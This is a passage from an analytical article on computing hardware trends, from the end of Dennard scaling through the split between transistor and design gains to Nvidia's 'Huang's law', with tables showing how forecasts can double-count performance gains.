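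Heat also limits the use of many cores. Engineers call the part of a chip that has to stay off "dark silicon", and Flamm cites a model that projected it could reach half of a chip's cores by 2018. He notes that personal computers were already slowing down or idling cores when users ran all of them hard.

The effect on ordinary programs was large. Growth in SPEC performance fell to about 33% a year between 2000 and 2004. From 2005 to 2016 it was 17% on integer programs and 25% on floating-point programs. At 17%, performance takes more than four years to double, so House's 18-month doubling no longer held for the speed of a single program.

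Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. Intel could keep introducing a new generation about every two years until 2014, nearly a decade later, because designers held clock speeds down and left parts of the chip idle. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat from ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. That argument fits the period when clock speeds were also rising, since chipmakers needed Dennard scaling to run every transistor at ever higher speeds, but they could go on making smaller transistors without it.

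### How far have the measures diverged?

The rates below show that density, speed and energy efficiency are no longer one trend, because the growth of one no longer determines the growth of the others. The rates for one core, whole processors and graphics chips come from *KHARMA* (Prather, 2024), a chapter on software for simulating black holes. The Intel rates follow from company figures that Flamm reproduces, and the Nvidia rate comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

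| Measure | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one processor core | 2008–2023 | 9% | 8.3 years |
| Speed of a whole processor | 2006–2023 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Peak throughput of graphics chips, 64-bit numbers | 2006–2023 | 40% | 2.0 years |
| Transistor density, Intel | 2002–2012 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Transistors per dollar, Intel | 2002–2012 | 19% | 4.0 years |
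| Throughput per watt, Nvidia data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |

Whole processors became about 110 times as fast in 17 years, while single cores became only about 3.5 times as fast in 15. The periods and chips differ, so small gaps between the rates mean little, but this gap is too large to dismiss. Prather's graphics chips improved at almost the rate of Moore's law, so their performance per transistor at 64-bit precision hardly changed. Multiplying their gains in throughput by the growth in transistor count would therefore count nearly all the growth twice.

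Density also grew faster than the number of transistors a dollar could buy. Intel fitted about 11 times as many transistors into each square millimetre in 2012 as in 2002, but processing each square millimetre cost almost twice as much, so transistors per dollar rose only about 5.6-fold. Flamm finds Intel's density figures suspiciously smooth and thinks they may come from a fitted trend, not from averages of actual chips. Some companies that buy chips from contract manufacturers reported that the cost of a transistor rose with the generation introduced around 2012. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips. The prices of finished chips also began to fall more slowly. In the five years to 2016, memory prices generally fell at half their earlier rates or less.

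Supercomputer performance has grown more slowly since 2013, but energy efficiency appears to have kept improving at about the same rate. Prather tracks the 500 fastest machines on a public list. Their average performance doubled about every year until 2013 and about every two years afterwards. Growth in their average power use also fell, from 47% a year to 10%. Dividing performance by power gives an efficiency gain of about 25% a year before 2013 and 27% after. The estimate is approximate because only some of the machines reported their power use, but it suggests that nearly all the slowdown in performance came from slower growth in power use.

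More recent evidence on density is thinner. Zhang puts the doubling time at more than three years, which means growth of at most 26% a year. He also warns against using transistor counts instead, because some products now combine several pieces of silicon in one package. In *CMOS 2.0*, Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025) describe how denser chips have improved performance, first through Dennard scaling, then through multiple cores and later through specialised circuits. They expect shrinking alone to stop delivering the gains the industry needs, and propose stacking layers of transistors that suit different tasks. Stacking could put more transistors above each square millimetre of a chip's base, but they warn that it could cause severe heat and power problems. Density could then rise quickly without much improvement in efficiency.

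On Nvidia's chips, by contrast, efficiency has grown much faster than density. If density doubles every three years, or grows by 26% a year, full Dennard scaling would raise operations per joule by 41% a year, and scaling with a fixed voltage would raise them by 12%. The Nvidia chips improved by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. That matches Koomey's original figure, but the causes must be partly different. Smaller transistors cannot account for all of the improvement, and the series moves from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers along the way. Combining the 26% and 55% growth rates would still give too high a figure, 96% a year, because throughput per watt already includes the energy that smaller transistors save.

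## How much did chip design add to better transistors?

Smaller transistors explain only part of the growth in chip performance since the 1980s. Engineers have also found better ways to arrange transistors, and forecasters often give this work, usually called design or architecture, its own growth rate. Researchers calculate design's contribution as the growth left over after subtracting the transistors' share, much as economists calculate productivity in growth accounting, so the result depends on how much they attribute to transistors.

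Suppose a new processor has 4× as many transistors as the old one, each switches 2× as fast, and programs run 6× as fast.

| What counts as the transistors' share | Transistors' share | Left for design |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed only | 2× | 3× |
| Speed and the square root of the count | 2 × 2 = 4× | 1.5× |
| Speed and the full count | 2 × 4 = 8× | 0.75× |

The factors in each row multiply to 6×, so no row counts a gain twice, but "design" means something different in each. In the first row, it includes everything engineers achieved by using the extra transistors. In the last, it includes only what they achieved beyond a gain proportional to the number of transistors, and here they fell short of that gain. Multiplying the first row's 3× by the 4× growth in transistor count would therefore count the extra transistors twice.

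### Ordinary processors

For ordinary processors, researchers have usually removed only the effect of switching speed. One method uses the time a simple logic gate takes to switch in each process technology. If gates have become four times as fast, the researchers assume that the old design could run at four times its clock speed. Main memory has sped up much less, so they also enlarge the design's cache (a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data). They quadruple the cache for each doubling of clock speed, so that the processor spends the same share of its time waiting for data.

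Researchers applied this method to a database of 790 commercial processors from about 40 years and found that faster transistors and better design contributed almost equally. Excluding the effect of transistor speed, performance still rose about 100-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the processors of around 2010. That figure includes gains from software. On one of the SPEC test programs, better compilers, which translate a program into a processor's instructions, raised scores 18-fold on the same hardware.

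A second method gives design a smaller share. It compares the same design on two process technologies, then two designs on the same technology, and multiplies the gains. Intel's processors became about 1,000 times as fast in the two decades to about 2010. By this method, faster transistors contributed a factor of almost 100 and design a factor of little more than 10.

Part of the disagreement may come from clock speed, which the second method treats as transistor speed. Designers also raised clock speed through pipelining. With faster gates alone, processors would have reached only about 500 million ticks per second by 2010, not several billion. Pollack, then head of Intel's microprocessor research, wrote in his slides *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* that clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation. Process technology would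 normally have given 1.5×. The rest came from shorter pipeline stages and from pushing the technology harder, so some of it could be counted as either chip design or better transistors.

### Why design gains cost transistors

Pollack also compared successive Intel designs made with the same process technology. The 486 had 3.1 times the area of the 386, the Pentium 3.2 times the area of the 486, and the Pentium Pro 2.1 times the area of the Pentium. A new design generally needed two to three times the area of its predecessor and ran integer programs 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The square roots of two and three are about 1.4 and 1.7, which is where Pollack's square-root rule comes from.

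The returns diminish because designers use the transistors for larger caches, circuits that start several instructions at once, and circuits that predict which instruction will come next, and each addition tends to help less than the one before. For example, a core that can run eight instructions at once gains little if most of them depend on one another's results.

Pollack's rule can account for nearly all of the hundredfold design gain. Transistor counts rose about 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 80386, and the square root of 16,000 is about 126. The match is looser than it looks, because compilers supplied part of the hundredfold gain and later chips spent many of their transistors on extra cores. But researchers who removed the effect of gate speed also found that the performance of individual processors rises roughly with the square root of their transistor counts.

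Much of what these studies call design was therefore a way of using the extra transistors that higher density provided. Those transistors would have done nothing without the engineering, but most of these designs would not have fitted on an older chip. The design gain thus depended on the growth in transistor count. This leads to double counting only if a forecaster multiplies the hundredfold design gain by the 16,000-fold growth in transistor count, which gives 1.6 million.

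Adding cores uses transistors more productively than building one larger core. Pollack expected two cores on one chip to deliver performance roughly in proportion to their area, provided there was work for both. Four times the transistors would then give up to 4× the throughput as four cores, compared with 2× as one large core. Performance per transistor would at best stay the same with four cores, and would halve with one large core.

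Some design changes raise performance per transistor. According to Pollack, letting one core work on two streams of instructions added about 10% to its logic and could increase throughput by 30% or more. Instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once added less than 10% to a chip's area and made some graphics and multimedia routines 1.5 to 4 times as fast. A forecaster could multiply these gains by growth in transistor count with little double counting, but only for programs that can use these features.

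### A survey of 4,031 chips

Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, collected specifications for 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. They group the chips by process technology and look at how density, area, clock speed and power changed, but they don't calculate what share of the gains came from design.

Among graphics chips made by TSMC, density depended almost entirely on the process technology. AMD and Nvidia chips made with the same process had similar densities, which suggests that designers had little influence on density. The largest chips also grew in area, so transistor counts rose faster than density. Power use by the leading graphics chips rose from about 150 to 300 watts, and throughput per watt doubled every three to four years.

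Sun and colleagues call clock speed the most important cause of faster graphics chips, because it tripled from about 600 million to 1.8 billion ticks per second. Their other figures suggest that the number of arithmetic units mattered more. If the trends they report all held from 2007 to 2019, throughput per watt rose 8- to 16-fold and power doubled, so throughput rose 16- to 32-fold. A threefold faster clock leaves a factor of between 5 and 11 for additional arithmetic units, which require more transistors. The faster clock wasn't purely a result of design either, since the biggest jump came in 2016, when Nvidia adopted a new process technology as well as a new design.

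### Specialized chips

The most thorough attempt to separate design from transistors concerns chips built for particular tasks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, define the "chip specialization return" as

return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties

The total gain can be in throughput or energy efficiency. This convention is the strictest of the three in the table above because it counts the number of transistors as a physical property, along with their speed. A return of 1× means that a chip improved exactly as much as expected from its transistors alone.

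To estimate the expected gain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics chips. It works in three steps:

1. They estimate a chip's transistor count from its area and process technology. Manufacturers name a technology by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser technologies, though the names no longer match any real dimension. In the fitted curve, doubling the area raises the transistor count by 1.84×, because designers find it harder to fill a large chip completely.
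2. They estimate how many of those transistors can be active at once, given the chip's clock speed and power limit.
3. They combine the active transistors with their speed to get the throughput the chip could reach on highly parallel work.

Power limits greatly reduce what large chips can do. A 5 nm chip of 800 square millimetres could in principle do about 1,000 times the work of a 45 nm chip of 25 square millimetres, but only about 300 times as much if its power is limited to 800 watts.

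Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the model to four kinds of chip. For graphics chips and neural networks, the transistor-driven gains in the table below are the total gains divided by the returns.

| Application | Total gain | Transistor-driven gain | Remainder (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin chips, throughput per area | 510× | 307× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders, throughput | 64× | more than 64× | below 1× |
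| Graphics chips, frame rates in games over six years | 4.2–5.9× | 4.0–4.4× | 0.95–1.4× |
| Graphics chips, frame rates from 65 nm to 16 nm | 13–16× | roughly 8–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Reprogrammable chips, AlexNet | 24× | at least 4× | up to 6× |
| Reprogrammable chips, VGG-16 | 9× | at least 1.5× | up to 6× |

Bitcoin mining is the simplest case. Miners compete to find a number that passes a test, and their chips do little except compute one fixed function, SHA-256, over and over. Between the first custom chips, at 130 nm, and those made at 16 nm, throughput per square millimetre rose 510-fold. As a multiplication, with the remainder less heavily rounded:

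307 (better transistors) × 1.66 (everything else) = 510

Transistors contributed 8.3 of the 9 doublings, and everything else contributed 0.7. The 307× gain from transistors is the product of gains in density and speed. If the node names were true dimensions, going from 130 nm to 16 nm would fit about 66 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. The remaining factor of about 4.7 would come mostly from faster clocks.

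Video decoders turn compressed video back into pictures. The fastest one in the sample, from 2017, had 64 times the throughput of the slowest, from 2006, and about 36 times as many transistors, so its performance per transistor was about 1.8× as high. Its transistors were also faster, and once Fuchs and Wentzlaff allowed for that, the return from design was below 1×. Energy efficiency improved by up to 34×, again with a return below 1× for the best chips.

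Fuchs and Wentzlaff assessed graphics chips using results from 24 popular games. Frame rates rose four- to sixfold in six years, while the return from chip design barely changed. A new design usually had a higher return than an older one on the same process technology, but the first designs on a newer technology tended to have a lower return than the last designs on the old one. The return then rose again as engineers learned to use the new technology. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal design had about the same return as its 65 nm Tesla design.

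Neural networks are the exception. The return rose by up to 6×, although all the chips used 28 nm or 20 nm technology. The chips were FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and they ran AlexNet and a larger image-recognition network, VGG-16. Researchers had been working on the problem for only about four years and were still finding better ways to solve it. The fastest chips, however, were faster because they used more of the available circuitry, and their return was no higher.

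The return includes gains from better algorithms and software as well as better circuits. For instance, some of the engineers used the Winograd transform, a mathematical shortcut that reduces the number of multiplications a neural network needs. A forecaster who multiplies the return by a separate estimate of algorithmic progress could count that shortcut twice.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that engineers have to find new designs and programming methods just to keep the return constant, because a chip with ten times as many transistors doesn't automatically do ten times as much. So a return of 1× doesn't mean that designers contributed nothing. In a simulation of 16 specialized chips, the largest source of extra speed was splitting work among more parallel units. This gain depends on both design and transistors, because engineers have to choose how to split the work and the units are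 made of transistors.

### What can design achieve without better transistors?

Bitcoin mining also shows that specialization can produce large gains on a fixed process technology. The best custom chips had about 600,000 times the throughput per area of an ordinary AMD processor. They were only about 600 times better than the first custom chips, so the first ones must already have been about 1,000 times better than the processor. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute most of that jump to specialization. An ordinary processor uses much of its area and energy to fetch instructions and control the order of operations, and a chip built for one task can avoid most of this overhead. They also report that Google's first TPU was 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors on neural networks.

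More recent evidence comes from Davies and Sankaralingam, in *Defying Moore*, who asked how much AI chips gain from process technology alone. They divide a program's running time into the shares limited by memory bandwidth (r_b), by arithmetic (r_c) and by delays in getting each operation started and finished (r_l). If a new technology speeds these up by factors of s_b, s_c and s_l, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_b/s_b + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

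Going from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and makes it 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. Davies and Sankaralingam assume no change in memory bandwidth, because manufacturers can improve the connections to memory without a new process technology. For delays they try several values, one of which is the square root of 6.7, or 2.6. For transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, they use shares of 26% for bandwidth, 64% for arithmetic and 10% for delays:

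1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

A chip that can do 14.5 times as much arithmetic would run the program only 2.9 times as fast, because the program spent a quarter of its old running time waiting for memory. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45×.

Davies and Sankaralingam call 2.9× the best case, but that figure depends on the shares put into the formula. The formula needs the shares on the older chip, although they calculated the 64% for a hypothetical 3 nm chip. When they measured BERT, an early transformer, on Nvidia's 12 nm V100 chip, arithmetic had a 72% share and delays had 3%. The formula gives 3.2× with those shares. When tested on real chips, the model slightly overestimated the gain from the V100 to its successor, the A100, predicting 2.3× for BERT when the measured gain was 2.1×.

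To test how much design alone could improve a chip, Davies and Sankaralingam simulated a specialized 12 nm chip called Galileo. One version had about the same peak throughput as Nvidia's 7 nm A100. Across a standard set of AI tasks, it averaged 2.5 times the A100's speed when running trained networks and 2.2 times when training them, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. Galileo moves data between its cores more efficiently, so its arithmetic circuits are idle less often.

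A larger version of Galileo beat Nvidia's 5 nm H100 by only 1.4× and 1.1×. It was as large as chipmakers can print, but its peak throughput was still lower than the H100's. It also did worse than the H100 at training BERT, because the H100 switches to 8-bit numbers. Davies and Sankaralingam note that Galileo could also use 8-bit numbers.

These comparisons are between a simulated chip and real ones, and nobody has built Galileo or its software. They still show that a better design can make up for process technology that is several generations older on a narrow range of work, but they suggest that the advantage shrinks as the competing chip gets better transistors.

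### Do design gains recur?

A growth rate for design makes sense only if engineers can keep finding gains of similar size. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that most of the gain from design in Bitcoin mining came from moving to new kinds of chip, and they call such a gain a "non-recurring boost". After the thousandfold jump to custom chips, miners got less than one further doubling from design. One later improvement, which shared work between two loops of the calculation, gave a 20% gain and could not be repeated.

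A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today gives two reasons for such diminishing returns. Engineers soon reach a reasonable design for a fixed, simple task and then have little left to optimize. Gains continue for tasks that can use any number of parallel units, such as graphics, but those gains depend on more transistors.

The gain from Galileo is similarly limited. Galileo has the same peak throughput as the A100 but does 2.5 times the work, so the A100 must have been using no more than about 40% of its peak. Engineers could get another 2.5× from the same source only if Galileo also left at least 60% of its peak throughput unused.

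Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, argues that better chip design could still bring many large gains. He works at Nvidia and writes that density rose only about 1.7× from 7 nm to 5 nm and less than 1.5× from 5 nm to 3 nm, so design must now supply most of the improvement. He thinks engineers have explored very few of the possible designs, because a well-funded company seriously considers perhaps 50 to 100 fundamentally different ones per generation. His main example is language models, which are limited by arithmetic when reading a prompt and by memory when writing an answer. Giving each task its own hardware could raise throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times, but chip companies kept selling one design for both.

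Sankaralingam proposes that AI systems search for such opportunities. In 165 trials, language models received a design problem from a published paper with the solution removed. They produced a workable idea in 95% of trials and the published solution in about a third. This is evidence that AI can generate plausible designs, but people had already solved these problems, so it is not evidence that enough large gains remain.

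New computing tasks may matter more than new ways of searching for better designs. Chip design gave a sixfold return on neural networks within a few years because the task was new, but almost none on video decoding and graphics, which engineers had studied for much longer. If important new tasks keep arriving, a series of one-time gains could look like a steady trend. To double performance every two years through design alone, engineers would need a new 2.5× gain about every two years and eight months, each from a source that earlier designs had not used up.

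## Is the growth of AI chip performance separate from Moore's law?

In the 2010s, chip designers began designing for neural networks. From Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to its H100 about a decade later, the peak speed of the company's AI chips rose about 1,000-fold, while their transistor count rose about 11-fold. People call this growth in speed "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some treat it as a successor to Moore's law. A forecaster who thought it was separate from Moore's law might multiply the two figures, which would count the extra transistors twice.

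### What does Huang's law claim?

The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2018 keynote in which Huang spoke of "a new law" and said that Nvidia's chips had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law. But doubling the number of transistors every two years gives only a 5.7-fold increase in five years. A tenfold increase matches a doubling every 18 months, which was David House's figure for chip speed.

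The claim soon moved from simulations to AI. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal used data from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, to report a 317-fold gain since 2012 for one class of AI calculations. Huang later credited Nvidia's lead over Moore's law to improving chips, systems, software libraries and algorithms together, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*. Multiplying a growth rate that already includes algorithms by a separate rate of algorithmic progress would count algorithmic gains twice.

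Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He compares the peak speed of single chips at inference, which means running a trained model, and treats more efficient models as an additional gain. The K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion. He splits the thousandfold gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process technology) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

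*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's article on Nvidia's blog, gives the same four factors and attributes the 2.5× to moving from 28 nm to 5 nm technology.

### How the design gains work

**Number formats.** A circuit multiplies two numbers much as people do long multiplication, combining every digit of one with every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. For a 45 nm process, Dally gives 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 32-bit integers and 0.2 for two 8-bit integers. This 15.5× saving is close to his factor of 16.

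But chips also have to move numbers around, and the energy this takes falls only in proportion to the number of bits. In one of Nvidia's experimental AI chips, arithmetic used about 47% of the energy. If halving the bits cut that part to a quarter and the rest to half, total energy would fall by about 2.6×, so two halvings would reduce it by much less than 16×.

A chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting the numbers it needs. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, however much arithmetic the instruction performs. The K20X's largest arithmetic instruction did one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia later added more complex instructions that multiply short lists of numbers, then small matrices (grids of numbers).

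| Instruction, 16-bit numbers | Operations | Arithmetic energy | Overhead | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four pairs multiplied and summed | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, close to Dally's 12.5×.

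**Sparsity.** Many of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Engineers can set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the network so that the others compensate. The chip stores only the remaining weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as completed, which doubles the chip's rated speed.

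These gains depend on one another. Dally's energy figures allow the four-way test for number formats and instructions, with 64 multiply-adds and the same overhead assumed at both lengths. The 32-bit matrix instruction is hypothetical.

| Energy for 64 multiply-adds | 32-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate instructions | 2,214 pJ | 2,016 pJ |
| One matrix instruction | 324 pJ | 140 pJ |

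Shorter numbers cut energy use by a factor of only 1.1 with the old instructions, because overhead takes most of the energy. With matrix instructions, they cut it by a factor of 2.3. Matrix instructions alone give a gain of 6.8×, so multiplying the two separate gains gives about 7.5×, but making both changes together gives 16×. Dally's factors can describe how Nvidia reached 1,000×, but a chip with only one of the changes wouldn't necessarily gain the factor he assigns to it.

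### Does the breakdown match the data sheets?

The K20X had 7.08 billion transistors and a power limit of 235 watts, according to TechPowerUp, a database of graphics hardware. Its 2,688 arithmetic units each did one multiplication and one addition per tick, at 732 million ticks per second, for a total of 3.94 trillion operations per second. Nvidia lists 80 billion transistors and up to 700 watts for the most powerful version of the H100. Nvidia's data sheet gives a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and sparsity.

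| Measure | K20X | H100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.08 billion | 80 billion | 11.3× |
| Power limit | 235 W | 700 W | 3.0× |
| Peak throughput, trillion operations per second | 3.94 | 3,958 | 1,005× |
| Throughput per transistor, operations per second | 556 | 49,500 | 89× |
| Throughput per watt, trillion operations per joule | 0.017 | 5.65 | 337× |

The thousandfold gain is therefore the product of an 11.3-fold increase in transistor count and an 89-fold increase in throughput per transistor. Multiplying it by the growth in transistor count again would count that growth twice. The result would be a gain of over 11,000×, which would imply that an H100 does about 45,000 trillion operations per second. Of the 10 doublings in the thousandfold gain, the extra transistors account for 3.5 and higher throughput per transistor accounts for 6.5.

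Dally's 2.5× for process technology is much smaller than 11.3× because it measures performance per watt. Dally (2026) explains this choice of measure in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, where he estimates a 3× gain from the move from 28 nm to 4 nm. He adds that the spacing between a chip's wires shrank by slightly less than 3× in that move. Shrinking the spacing by 3× in both directions would fit nine times as many wires and transistors into the same area, so a modest gain in efficiency is compatible with a large rise in transistor count.

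In Dally's breakdown, the extra transistors contribute mainly through the other factors. A matrix instruction that does 64 multiplications at once needs 64 multipliers, all made of transistors. Reading the breakdown as "2.5× from Moore's law, 400× from design" therefore relies on the narrowest possible definition of the transistors' share.

The breakdown also has no factor for power, although the H100 can draw three times as much as the K20X. If all four of Dally's factors measured energy efficiency, three times the power would have made the chip 3,000 times as fast. But throughput per watt rose 337×. Dividing by the 2.5× for process leaves 135×, a third of the 400× he gives for the other three factors. At least one of those factors must therefore include gains that came from using more power.

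### What changes at equal precision?

The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. Choosing a different H100 figure changes the result by up to a factor of four.

| H100 figure | Throughput gain over K20X | Gain per transistor | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, sparse | 1,005× | 89× | 337× |
| 8-bit, dense | 502× | 44× | 169× |
| 16-bit, dense | 251× | 22× | 84× |

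"Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication, including those by zero. The figures are easy to mix up because the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second for both 8-bit dense and 16-bit sparse arithmetic.

The K20X had no 16-bit arithmetic, so even the last row includes one halving of precision. A comparison at equal precision can start with the P100 of 2016. Dally's chart gives the P100's 16-bit speed, and slides from an earlier talk at MLSys, a machine-learning conference, give the A100's 16-bit dense speed.

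| Chip | Speed in Dally's chart | 16-bit dense speed |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21.2 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| V100 | 125 trillion | 125 trillion |
| A100 | 1,248 trillion | 312 trillion |
| H100 | 4,000 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Growth, P100 to H100 | 189× | 47× |

Most of the 47× is a real increase in the number of 16-bit operations a chip can do per second, but a large part of it came in one step. The V100, the first of these chips with matrix instructions, was 5.9 times as fast as the P100. The next two steps were gains of 2.5× and 3.2×.

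Dally reports that Nvidia's next design, Blackwell, achieves a 5,000× gain over the K20X in 12 years. That implies about 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100's peak. But this figure is for 4-bit numbers, and a Blackwell GPU has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) instead of one, each about as large as chipmakers can print. Dally said the gain was "really 2,500" because of the second die.

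Nvidia's data sheets show that throughput doubles each time the numbers get half as long. If the same holds for Blackwell, then

5 (H100 to Blackwell) = 2 (half as many bits) × 2 (two dies) × 1.25 (everything else)

At equal precision, each Blackwell die is only about 25% faster than an H100. If each die had 25% more transistors than an H100, or 100 billion, throughput per transistor would be unchanged. Energy efficiency improved somewhat more, by a factor of 1.6. The B200, a Blackwell chip, needs 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, while the H100 needs 0.71.

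Someone buying packages can reasonably measure speed per package rather than per die. But it is a mistake to multiply speed per package by the number of dies, or to assume that Nvidia can double the number of dies in every generation without raising power or cost.

All these figures are peak rates, and software determines how much of that peak people can use. Dally says that six months of software tuning raised the H100's speed on a standard set of AI tests by 2.5 to 3 times. That gain appears in neither the chip's peak speed nor the number of operations a model needs. A forecaster who measures hardware progress by test times has already included the gain, and adding a separate factor for better software would count it twice.

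### Is lower precision a hardware gain or an algorithmic one?

Lower numerical precision is the gain that forecasts are most likely to count twice, because chip designers and AI researchers can both fairly claim credit for it. Designers build circuits for shorter numbers and researchers find ways to keep models accurate when using them, but neither advance is worth much without the other.

The double counting in the earlier 8-bit example could easily happen with Blackwell. If a developer reports a 2× gain from moving a model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and a hardware analyst reports a 5× gain for Blackwell at 4 bits over the H100 at 8 bits, the combined gain is 5×, not 10×, because the 5× already includes the 2×. Sparsity creates the same problem if a researcher reports a gain from removing half a model's weights and the chip's rated speed already assumes their removal.

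Counting operations avoids the double counting but can overstate the gain from lower precision. If the 4-bit model needs 20% more operations to reach the same accuracy, doubling the speed yields only a 1.7× gain. The extra 20% should count as a loss in the algorithmic factor.

Nvidia's 4-bit format shows how closely the two kinds of work overlap. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so engineers have to choose them well. They use two numerical methods, which Dally describes in his lecture:

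1. Clipping leaves rare, very large numbers outside the range and rounds them to its edge. The 16 values can then lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six.
2. Vector scaling gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so that a group of small numbers can use a narrower range than a group of large ones. This gains roughly another bit of accuracy.

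### What happens when the bits run out?

Nvidia cut its number formats from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. If each halving kept doubling throughput, those two would multiply it by 4. Dally's factor for number formats rises from 16× for the H100 to 32× for Blackwell, so he also counts the latest halving as a doubling, although he says multiplication itself became almost four times more efficient.

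Several overheads don't shrink along with the numbers. Each group of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, so a "4-bit" number occupies 4.5 bits. With the same scaling, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits and 1-bit numbers 1.5, so these two halvings would cut storage by only 1.8× and 1.7×. Sums also need more bits than the numbers that go into them. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers can give an 8-bit result, and the chip has to add up many such results before it can round the total to four bits.

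Rounding errors also grow as numbers use fewer bits. With 4-bit integers, the worst error is 33% of the number being rounded. A 4-bit floating-point format reduces this to 13%, and a logarithmic format, which spaces values by equal ratios, reduces it to 9%. Logarithmic formats also make multiplication easier, because adding two logarithms multiplies the numbers, but they make addition harder. Choosing a better format can recover some accuracy without adding bits, but it won't produce another eightfold reduction in the number of bits.

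When asked what comes after 4-bit numbers, Dally said chips could use "quite a bit less than four bits". He also mentioned arithmetic coding, which can store common values in less than one bit each on average. A chip would then have less data to move, but it would still have to decode the values before doing ordinary arithmetic with them. Dally expects several more doublings from number formats, but accepts that they will be harder than the early ones.

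### Could Huang's law continue without Moore's law?

Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, argued in ExtremeTech in 2020 that Huang's law does not exist. As The Chip Letter quotes him, he objected that Huang's law "can't exist independently of Moore's Law", that eight years of data were too few to establish a law, and that manufacturers had been picking "low-hanging fruit" that would run out. He proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether the growth lasted.

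The first objection, that the trends depend on each other, is partly right. The H100's matrix units need far more transistors than the K20X had. But if a chip with only the K20X's 7 billion transistors could match the H100's throughput per transistor, it would be 89 times as fast as the K20X. This estimate is generous because the H100's transistors also use less energy per switch, but it still supports The Chip Letter's reply that progress without Moore's law would have been slower but still dramatic. Better number formats and instructions are separate gains, even though Nvidia needed more transistors to make full use of them.

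It is less clear whether the gains Dally describes can be repeated. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% in current chips, so removing all of it would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient. Skipping half the multiplications gave a factor of two once, and another would require setting half of the remaining weights to zero without losing accuracy.

The growth since Hruska wrote offers an early test. The following figures exclude gains from sparsity, lower precision and a second die, assuming each halving of precision doubles performance.

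| Gain in peak speed | K20X to A100, 2012–2020 | A100 to Blackwell, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As Nvidia presents it | 317× | 16× |
| Without sparsity | 158× | 16× |
| Also at equal precision | 40× | 8× |
| Also per die | 40× | 4× |
| Last row as growth per year | 1.6× | 1.4× |

Nvidia's own figures doubled about every year in both periods, so Huang's law appears to have held so far. In the bottom row, however, growth has slowed since 2020 to a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Four years and two new designs are too little to establish a trend, and the rate depends on which chips one compares. But a quarter of Blackwell's advantage over the A100, measured in doublings, came from using shorter numbers, and another quarter came from adding a second die.

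The Chip Letter suggests a weaker version of the law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but the rate falls over time. It cites an estimate from Epoch AI that 16-bit performance grew 32% a year from 2008 to 2025, or about 16-fold per decade. That estimate appears to leave out matrix units, which Epoch AI's chart plots separately, so it probably understates what AI programs gained. The gap between it and the thousandfold figure shows how widely estimates for a similar period can differ when people count different operations.

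### How do these choices affect forecasts?

In one online debate about AI timelines, a participant took Huang's law to mean growth of 4 to 10 times a year. Another replied that Huang's own 25-fold gain in five years is only 1.9× a year. The first participant then compared Nvidia graphics cards from 2008 and 2018 and claimed roughly a thousandfold gain in ten years. The claim shrinks as the comparison becomes more careful:

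- The speeds quoted, about 400 billion and 110,592 billion operations per second, give 276×.
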